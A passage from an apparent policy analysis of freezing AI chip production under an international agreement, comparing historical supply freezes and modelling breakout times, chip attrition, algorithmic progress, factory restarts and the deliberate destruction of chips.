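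Some people also used CFCs illegally much later. Scientists measuring the air found more of one CFC than the bans could explain, and investigators then found people using it in China. *Chilling News*, by the environmental group NRDC, cautions that this may not account for the whole excess. Governments at least learned from the air measurements that something was wrong. They could not detect secret chip production this way, because the chips leave no trace in the atmosphere.

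The protocol is still one of the most successful environmental treaties because it mainly needed to end production of the chemicals. A chip freeze meant only to stop computing power from growing could succeed in a similar way. But the protocol did little to shrink existing stocks, which a freeze meant to reduce computing power would need to do.

A cloud company with many ageing servers and no legal source of replacement memory stacks would be in a similar position to the refrigerator owner. It would want parts badly, and a country that joined the freeze late could sell them. Starting the freeze everywhere at once would remove the gap between countries' start dates that CFC smugglers used, but the demand for parts would remain.

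### Machine guns in America

On 19 May 1986 a law known as the Hughes Amendment froze the civilian supply of machine guns in the United States by banning civilians from buying newly made ones. Civilians could keep and trade any machine gun already on the federal register, and makers could still sell new ones to the police and the armed forces.

AmmoLand (2026), a gun-rights website, explains that each machine gun that wears out or is destroyed permanently reduces the civilian pool. This is a purely passive build-down, and it seems to be extremely slow. Guns & Ammo cites a federal count of 630,019 registered machine guns, but that count is a poor guide to how fast the civilian pool is shrinking because it also covers guns held by dealers and public agencies, including ones made after the ban.

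The rise in prices is much clearer. Before the ban, a military-style M16 cost within $100 of the AR-15, its semi-automatic civilian version, according to the gun magazine Recoil. AmmoLand says some registered models now cost more than a new luxury car. Both outlets oppose the ban and have reason to stress its downsides, but prices would be expected to rise when supply is fixed and demand can grow.

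An owner won't throw away a gun worth as much as a car. Owners can also replace a worn barrel or spring without losing the registration, because American law attaches the registration to the receiver, the frame that holds the working parts. They can therefore keep repairing a gun for as long as its receiver survives.

Buyers and makers also had a chance to stock up before the ban. Frank Iannamico writes in *Small Arms Review* that many manufacturers knew it was coming, and that people could still register new machine guns until the day before it took effect, so anyone with parts had a reason to hurry.

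The price effect should carry over to chips, as the higher rents during the 2026 shortage suggest, and the rule on spare parts should matter for them too. A chip stock would shrink faster than the stock of registered machine guns has, though nobody can say by how much. Many of those guns belong to collectors who seldom fire them, while owners run AI chips for much of the day and pay for power and space.

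### Which of these goods chips resemble

The cases differ mainly in who controls the rate of loss. Tritium decays at a rate no owner can change, so a government can work out decades ahead how much it will have. The signatories of the Washington treaty set an age for replacing ships and a timetable for scrapping them, which made the fall in numbers predictable as long as they kept to it. In 1930 they chose not to, and had to name ships to scrap instead. Owners of refrigerators and machine guns each decided when to give up their old equipment, and a ban on new supplies gave many of them a reason to wait.

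AI chips are like refrigerators and machine guns in that their owners can make them last. Refrigerators are the closer match, since chips and refrigerators are both working machines that need servicing and sometimes aren't worth the cost of running.

A compulsory retirement age could put chips in the same group as battleships, but the naval record suggests that such a rule may not hold during a total freeze. Governments agreed to retire their ships when they expected to replace them, then allowed themselves to keep the old ones when the replacements were postponed.

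In 1983, US senators including William Cohen and Sam Nunn proposed a nuclear "build-down", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would each remove two older warheads for every new one they deployed. President Reagan adopted a version that also required a minimum cut of about 5% a year, so that a side that deployed no new warheads would still have to reduce its stock. The Soviet Union didn't accept it.

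## What a shrinking stock does to breakout time

How fast a state could break out depends on how much computing the forbidden capability takes and how many chips the state can put to work on it:

breakout time = work needed ÷ usable stock

Suppose again that the forbidden model takes 3 million H100-equivalents running for a month, that the leading state has 14.4 million, and that its rival has 2 million. The leader would finish in about 6 days and the rival in 45. If both stocks fell by half, the leader would need about 12.5 days and the rival 90.

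The 3 million figure is invented, but it is reasonable for a large project. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and training. If the other four leading developers split theirs the same way, all five had about 3 million H100-equivalents on research and training at the end of 2025. The forbidden model would then take a month of all that computing. That month would have to cover experiments as well as the final training run, and Epoch estimates that experiments used more of OpenAI's computing than final runs did in 2024.

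Having fewer chips slows only part of a breakout. If the leader's government needed 30 days to clear civilian work off its machines and assemble a team, halving the leader's chip stock would lengthen the breakout from about 36 days to 42.5, an increase of only 17%.

The size of the stock also matters little if the forbidden capability requires little computing power. A rival that had lost 99% of its 2 million H100-equivalents could still perform 10^24 operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose for training runs, in about seven hours at peak speed. A state that already had a dangerous model would only have to run it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a cluster of a few. A smaller stock therefore protects mainly against large models that nobody has trained yet.

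Breakout times also depend on when the freeze starts. If national shares stayed the same, the 53 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2026 would allow the leader to break out in 2.4 days and the rival in 17. Halving that stock would raise the times to 4.7 and 34 days, still shorter than at the end of 2025 without any reduction. The examples that follow use the 2025 stocks, so they overstate breakout times for a freeze that starts later.

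### What a freeze gains before any chips fail

A production freeze helps from the first day because it stops computing power from growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A rival that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it cheated after one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same throughout, but the rival has more chips the longer it waits.

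A freeze would hold that catch-up time at 12 months in Gan's model, as long as algorithms didn't improve. Halving the computing in Gan's simplified formula lengthens it only to about 14 months. The increase is small because Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing, and that a rival gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Halving the rate at which those ideas spread would add almost three months.

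The starting figures in Gan's model are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The simple formula fits a state that already knows how to build the AI system and only needs to run the computation. Gan's model fits a state that still has research to do, so it probably gives a better estimate of what halving the chip stock would achieve when nobody has yet reached the capability.

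### Equal losses leave the ratio alone

If both sides lose the same share of their chips, the ratio between their breakout times doesn't change. Call the leader's stock S, the rival's R, the work needed W, and the share of chips still working s. Then

rival's time ÷ leader's time = (W / sR) ÷ (W / sS) = S / R

The s cancels out of the ratio, so 45 days against 6 and 90 days against 12.5 are both about seven to one. But the difference grows from 39 days to 78, so the leader's head start gets longer.

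If inspectors take 30 days to notice a violation, the halving protects the leader more than the rival. Inspectors would catch the rival 60 days before it finished, up from 15, but they would still catch the leader more than two weeks after it finished. The leader would need 30 days only once its stock had fallen by 79%. That would happen after about 17 years if 9% of chips failed each year, after 51 years if 3% did, or late in the sixth year if owners retired every chip at six years old. By then the rival would need seven months to break out.

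### Shrinking only the leader's stock

The ratio changes if the leader's stock shrinks and the rival's doesn't. The gap is 7 to 1 when chips are counted by location. When they are counted by owner, leaving out smuggled chips, the five largest American owners alone hold about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies, so 15 to 1 is a fair round figure for the two countries.

If a leader with 15 times its rival's computing power replaced no chips while the rival replaced its own losses, the two would reach parity once the leader's stock had halved about 3.9 times (log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9). This would take about 29 years at an annual failure rate of 9% and 89 years at 3%. It would take about 19 years if chips failed at 2% a year until they were eight years old and at 20% a year after that. If the leader had to scrap every chip at six years old, it would reach parity late in the sixth year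 and run out of chips about six weeks later.

A leading country is unlikely to accept this willingly, but it might under threat. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments then sign a mostly one-sided agreement. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States, which has about 80% of the world's chips. China may get older AI models or a share of the economic gains.

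A rival that kept its factories open would close the gap mostly by building new chips. Suppose it started with 2 million H100-equivalents and added 1.3 million a year, a generous guess for Huawei. If both sides lost 3% of their chips a year, the rival would catch up with the leader in a little over eight years. In that time the leader would lose about 3 million and the rival would gain about 9 million.

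### A common ceiling

One way to make such a deal fairer is to freeze the leader and let the rival build up to a ceiling that applies to both. The ceiling has to be low enough for inspectors to have time to act:

highest safe ceiling = work needed ÷ detection time

If a breakout takes 3 million H100-equivalent-months of work and detection takes one month, the ceiling is 3 million H100-equivalents. At a ceiling of 5 million, the rival's breakout time would fall from 45 days to 18, which is too short for the breakout to be detected in time. The leader would stay above the ceiling for about 11 years at a 9% failure rate and 35 years at 3%. During that time, neither side could count on detecting the other's breakout before it was complete.

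Gan finds that equal computing power creates a similar problem. A rival with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Preventing it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A common ceiling therefore makes an agreement easier to sign, but also harder to police unless the ceiling is low.

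### When one fleet is older

Two states with the same rules can lose chips at different rates if one has older chips. The United States probably has the newer chips, since its share of new computing power has been rising. Suppose the leader's yearly additions grew 2.5-fold a year before the freeze and the rival's grew by 50% a year. If both retired chips at six years old, the leader would have 60% of its stock after five years and the rival 37%. The ratio of the leader's stock to the rival's would rise from about 7 to 1 to nearly 12 to 1.

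The effect is smaller if chips leave the stock only when they break. At a constant failure rate, age makes no difference. If the annual failure rate jumps from 2% to 20% at age eight, the ratio would rise to about 8.6 to 1 after eight years and stay there. If the leader had the older fleet, the gap would narrow instead. A rival with older chips would therefore want a schedule that removes equal shares of computing power from both sides, regardless of chip age.

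### Algorithms that need fewer chips

So far the work needed has stayed fixed, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If they cut the work needed by a factor a each year while the stock loses a share r, then

next year's breakout time = this year's ÷ (a × (1 − r))

Breakout time shrinks if a, the yearly improvement factor, exceeds 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of chips that fail each year. The break-even improvement is 1.03-fold a year at a 3% failure rate and 1.10-fold at 9%. If the stock had grown 2.5-fold a year before the freeze and chips retired at six years old, the break-even improvement over the first four years would average about 1.04-fold a year.

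Nearly every estimate of algorithmic progress is far higher. The newest is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5, which Tadepalli (2026) gets in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by pooling four measurements. The main measurement comes from earlier work by Gundlach and colleagues, who used the prices of openly available models to estimate how much computing it takes to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions.

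Breakout time depends more on how quickly the compute needed for training falls, and estimates of that rate are higher still and less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that gives a two- to sixfold reduction a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

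MIRI's figures are high partly because they measure catching up to existing models. For each level of capability, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached it with the least computing power. Epoch warns that such lines are often based on only a few models, and one of them implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Some of the gain also comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which doesn't help a state build something stronger than any existing model. The lower estimates are probably more relevant for a breakout to a new capability.

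The table shows what each rate would mean for a shrinking stock. The last two columns give how long better algorithms would take to cancel a one-off cut.

| Fall in work needed each year | Estimate | Yearly loss of chips needed to keep up | Time gained by halving the stock | Time gained by a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Tadepalli, low end | 34% | 20 months | 5.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli, pooled | 60% | 9 months | 2.5 years |
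| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 71% | 7 months | 22 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 90% | 4 months | 12 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast | 95% | 3 months | 9 months |

With 2.5-fold progress and a 3% chip failure rate each year, the rival's breakout time would fall from 45 days to about 19 after one year and 3 after three years. The leader's would fall from 6 days to about half a day over the same three years. A stock losing 9% a year would roughly offset progress only if progress were 1.1-fold a year, the extreme low end of Epoch's published uncertainty range.

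This is why the most detailed treaty proposal, by Scher and colleagues, pairs limits on chips with a ban on research that advances general AI capabilities or endangers verification. Barnett thinks governments will probably need some such restriction if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months, and he classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. This is easier because fairly few people can advance the frontier, but it would largely fail if AI systems did the research themselves.

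### Would fewer chips slow the research?

Researchers test new ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips might slow the progress that shortens breakout time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments and for training among the possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and good data. How much a freeze would slow research depends on which of these bottlenecks is tightest.

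Whitfill and colleagues assume that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much computing goes into experiments, and that ideas get harder to find. On these assumptions, if computing grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast. If computing stopped growing, progress would continue but slow down. Suppose better algorithms let each chip do 2.5 times as much after one year, and each later year added the same absolute amount. The work needed would then fall 5.5-fold over three years, instead of the 16-fold it would fall if the gain were 2.5-fold every year. That is still much faster than attrition. With 3% of chips failing each year, the rival's breakout time would drop from 45 days to about 9 over the three years.

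Some experimental evidence points the same way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better algorithms bring larger gains in larger training runs. By Epoch's account, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A state with few chips would therefore get less out of the same ideas. However, the experiments were tiny, and applying the results to large models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

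Data may be the other big source of progress. Epoch argues that cleaner and partly artificial training data explains many of the recent gains, and that AI improved in the year before its review without much growth in the computing power used for training. Such data would keep improving during a freeze.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for scarce computing. They estimated an elasticity of substitution from how four AI developers changed their mix of staff and computing as the prices of each changed from 2014 to 2024. A value above 1 means that extra labour can replace computing fairly easily, and a value near 0 means that it can't. Their first model gave 2.58. Their second, which counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI model, gave roughly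 zero.

Both answers come from the same 27 observations, and the paper doesn't establish which model is right. It also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. Even the second model may be less encouraging for a freeze than it looks, because if the largest training runs shrank along with the stock, a company could run as many near-full-size experiments as before.

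Tadepalli's simulations address the worst case, in which AI does the research and progress speeds up without new chips. He holds computing fixed, as a freeze would, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of runs. He cautions that this figure isn't a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. His model also leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, which a freeze would create.

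Governments could also keep AI research supplied by taking chips from other uses. Slowing research by making chips scarce would therefore require either a very deep cut in the number of chips or a limit on the computing any research group may use.

### Guesses about the delay

Published figures for how much time a halt in chip production would gain are guesses. One commenter in an online discussion thought that stopping all processor production worldwide would make the wait for superhuman AI between 1.3 and 3 times as long, adding no more than a few years, and believed that existing chips are enough to build such an AI. The Lightcone staff member who proposed heavy restrictions on chip supply in response to the AI Futures Project's scenario guessed a much larger gain of 15 to 30 years in many cases, but neither person showed a calculation.

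The lower guess agrees fairly well with simple arithmetic. Suppose the AI in question arrives when chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency reach a certain level. If chips grow c-fold a year and efficiency a-fold, stopping the chips lengthens the wait by a factor of

1 + ln c / ln a

If the computing stock and algorithmic efficiency both grow 2.5-fold a year, the wait doubles. With tenfold progress in algorithms it becomes 1.4 times as long, and with 1.5-fold progress 3.2 times. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown faster than the stock, about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Using that figure instead of 2.5-fold growth in the stock makes the wait 2.8 times as long rather than twice as long.

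A freeze would also have to slow algorithmic progress drastically to gain 15 to 30 years. Suppose that without a freeze at the end of 2026, chips and algorithms would each improve 2.5-fold a year and superintelligence would arrive about three and a half years later, in 2030. Algorithmic progress would then have to fall to between 21% and 41% a year. The Lightcone staff member expected scarce chips to slow research a lot, but the evidence on bottlenecks is not strong enough to show that they would slow it that much.

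### Restarting the factories

A state that left the agreement could also start making chips again. It could do so fastest at a plant that had stayed open, for example by switching from AI processors to phone chips, because the machines would still be running and the plant would mainly need the right masks. Idle plants take longer to restart. In 2021 a winter storm cut power to two factories in Austin, Texas, owned by the chipmaker NXP. NXP says a planned shutdown of one plant normally takes about a week and the restart two more. After the storm, workers had to test nearly 1,000 machines in each plant, and the company was still checking the buildings' safety a month later.

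A production cap that keeps plants partly running would make it easier to return to full output than a complete freeze would. During a pandemic closure in 2022, a Chinese plant kept running at 25 to 30% of capacity and lost only about two weeks of new wafers, according to TrendForce's *UMC HJTC Resumes Operation, Wafer Input Loss at 2 Weeks and Manageable* (2022).

After the machines restart, a wafer still has to go through up to 1,000 steps over several months, according to Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (2026). ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, puts the full production cycle at 12 weeks to more than six months, including packaging and testing. A well-kept plant would therefore deliver its first finished chips roughly three and a half to seven months after the order to restart.

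Those estimates come from plants that were idle for weeks. After several idle years, engineers would have moved to other jobs, suppliers of specialised chemicals and parts might have closed, and the machines would need repairs from companies with few repair staff left. Owners also tend not to keep plants they can't use. IC Insights' *IC Manufacturers Close or Repurpose 83 Wafer Fabs During Great Recession* (2015) counts 83 plants that chipmakers closed or converted between 2009 and 2014, though most were older plants that used smaller wafers. The United States' failed attempt to repair the tritium reactor also suggests that production can be hard to restart after a long halt.

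The leader in the worked example could finish the forbidden model in days on its existing chips, while new chips would take months. Restarting factories would be the faster way to break out only if finishing the model on existing chips took longer than the restart. If a restart took five months, the stock would have to be below 600,000 H100-equivalents for that to be true. China had well over that at the end of 2025, so either side would need deep cuts to get there.

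Slow chip production could be a bigger problem for the side that complies than for the side that cheats. In Gan's example, both governments will pay for enough monitoring only if a cheating rival would need at least 6.9 months plus the other side's response time to catch up. If the other side had to wait five months for new chips before it could respond, the total would be 11.9 of the 12 months available. A state relying on a freeze would be safer if it could respond with chips it already has, such as monitored chips that it could legally return to AI research once the other side broke the agreement.

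### Destroying the same share at once

Two states could also shrink their stocks by destroying chips on an agreed date. The table compares destroying chips with letting them wear out as ways to halve the leader's stock from 14.4 million to 7.2 million H100-equivalents. Both cases assume that production has stopped, because factories working at the 2026 rate would replace the lost 7.2 million in under three months.

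| | Attrition | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halve the stock | About 5 years with retirement at age six, 7 at a 9% failure rate, 23 at 3% | Weeks |
| Leader's breakout time after one year, at a 3% failure rate | 6.4 days | 12.9 days |
| Time to rebuild what has gone | Six to ten months, but little has gone in the early years | Six to ten months |
| Working hardware lost | Little, unless the rules force owners to scrap it | About $200 billion at 2025 prices |

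The rebuilding time consists of three and a half to seven months to restart production and 2.6 months of output at the 2026 rate, assuming the leader could buy everything the factories made. A state that destroyed its chips could therefore rebuild its stock, but only by making new ones, which inspectors would have a good chance of detecting. Under attrition, a state that changes its mind in the first few years still has nearly all its chips. An attrition agreement is therefore easier to sign but gives the other side less protection.

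The freeze itself would probably cost the industry more than the $200 billion loss. CNAS (2026) reports that five American companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. A freeze would make much of that spending pointless even if no chips were destroyed.

The strongest argument for destroying chips is that it shortens the period in which a state could finish the forbidden model before inspectors noticed. If chips wore out at ordinary failure rates, this period would last decades for the leader. Destroying half the leader's stock would raise its breakout time to only 12.5 days, still less than the 30 that inspectors need. Destroying 80% would raise it to 31 days and end the period, but if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, breakout time would fall below 30 days again in a little over two weeks.

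To keep the leader's breakout time above 30 days for three years at that rate of progress, the parties would have to destroy almost 99% of its stock, leaving about 190,000 H100-equivalents. With so few legal chips left, even a small hidden stock could determine the outcome of a breakout. Cutting detection time from 30 days to 10 would reduce the computing the leader could do before being detected by as much as destroying two-thirds of its chips, and would require destroying far less hardware.

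Deep cuts also risk putting the leader behind its rival while they are under way. If the leader destroyed 90% of its chips before the rival started, it would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents against the rival's 2 million. The parties could avoid this by each destroying a tenth of their original stock at a time and checking the result before the next round. The leader would stay ahead until the last round, and either side could stop if the other failed to match it.
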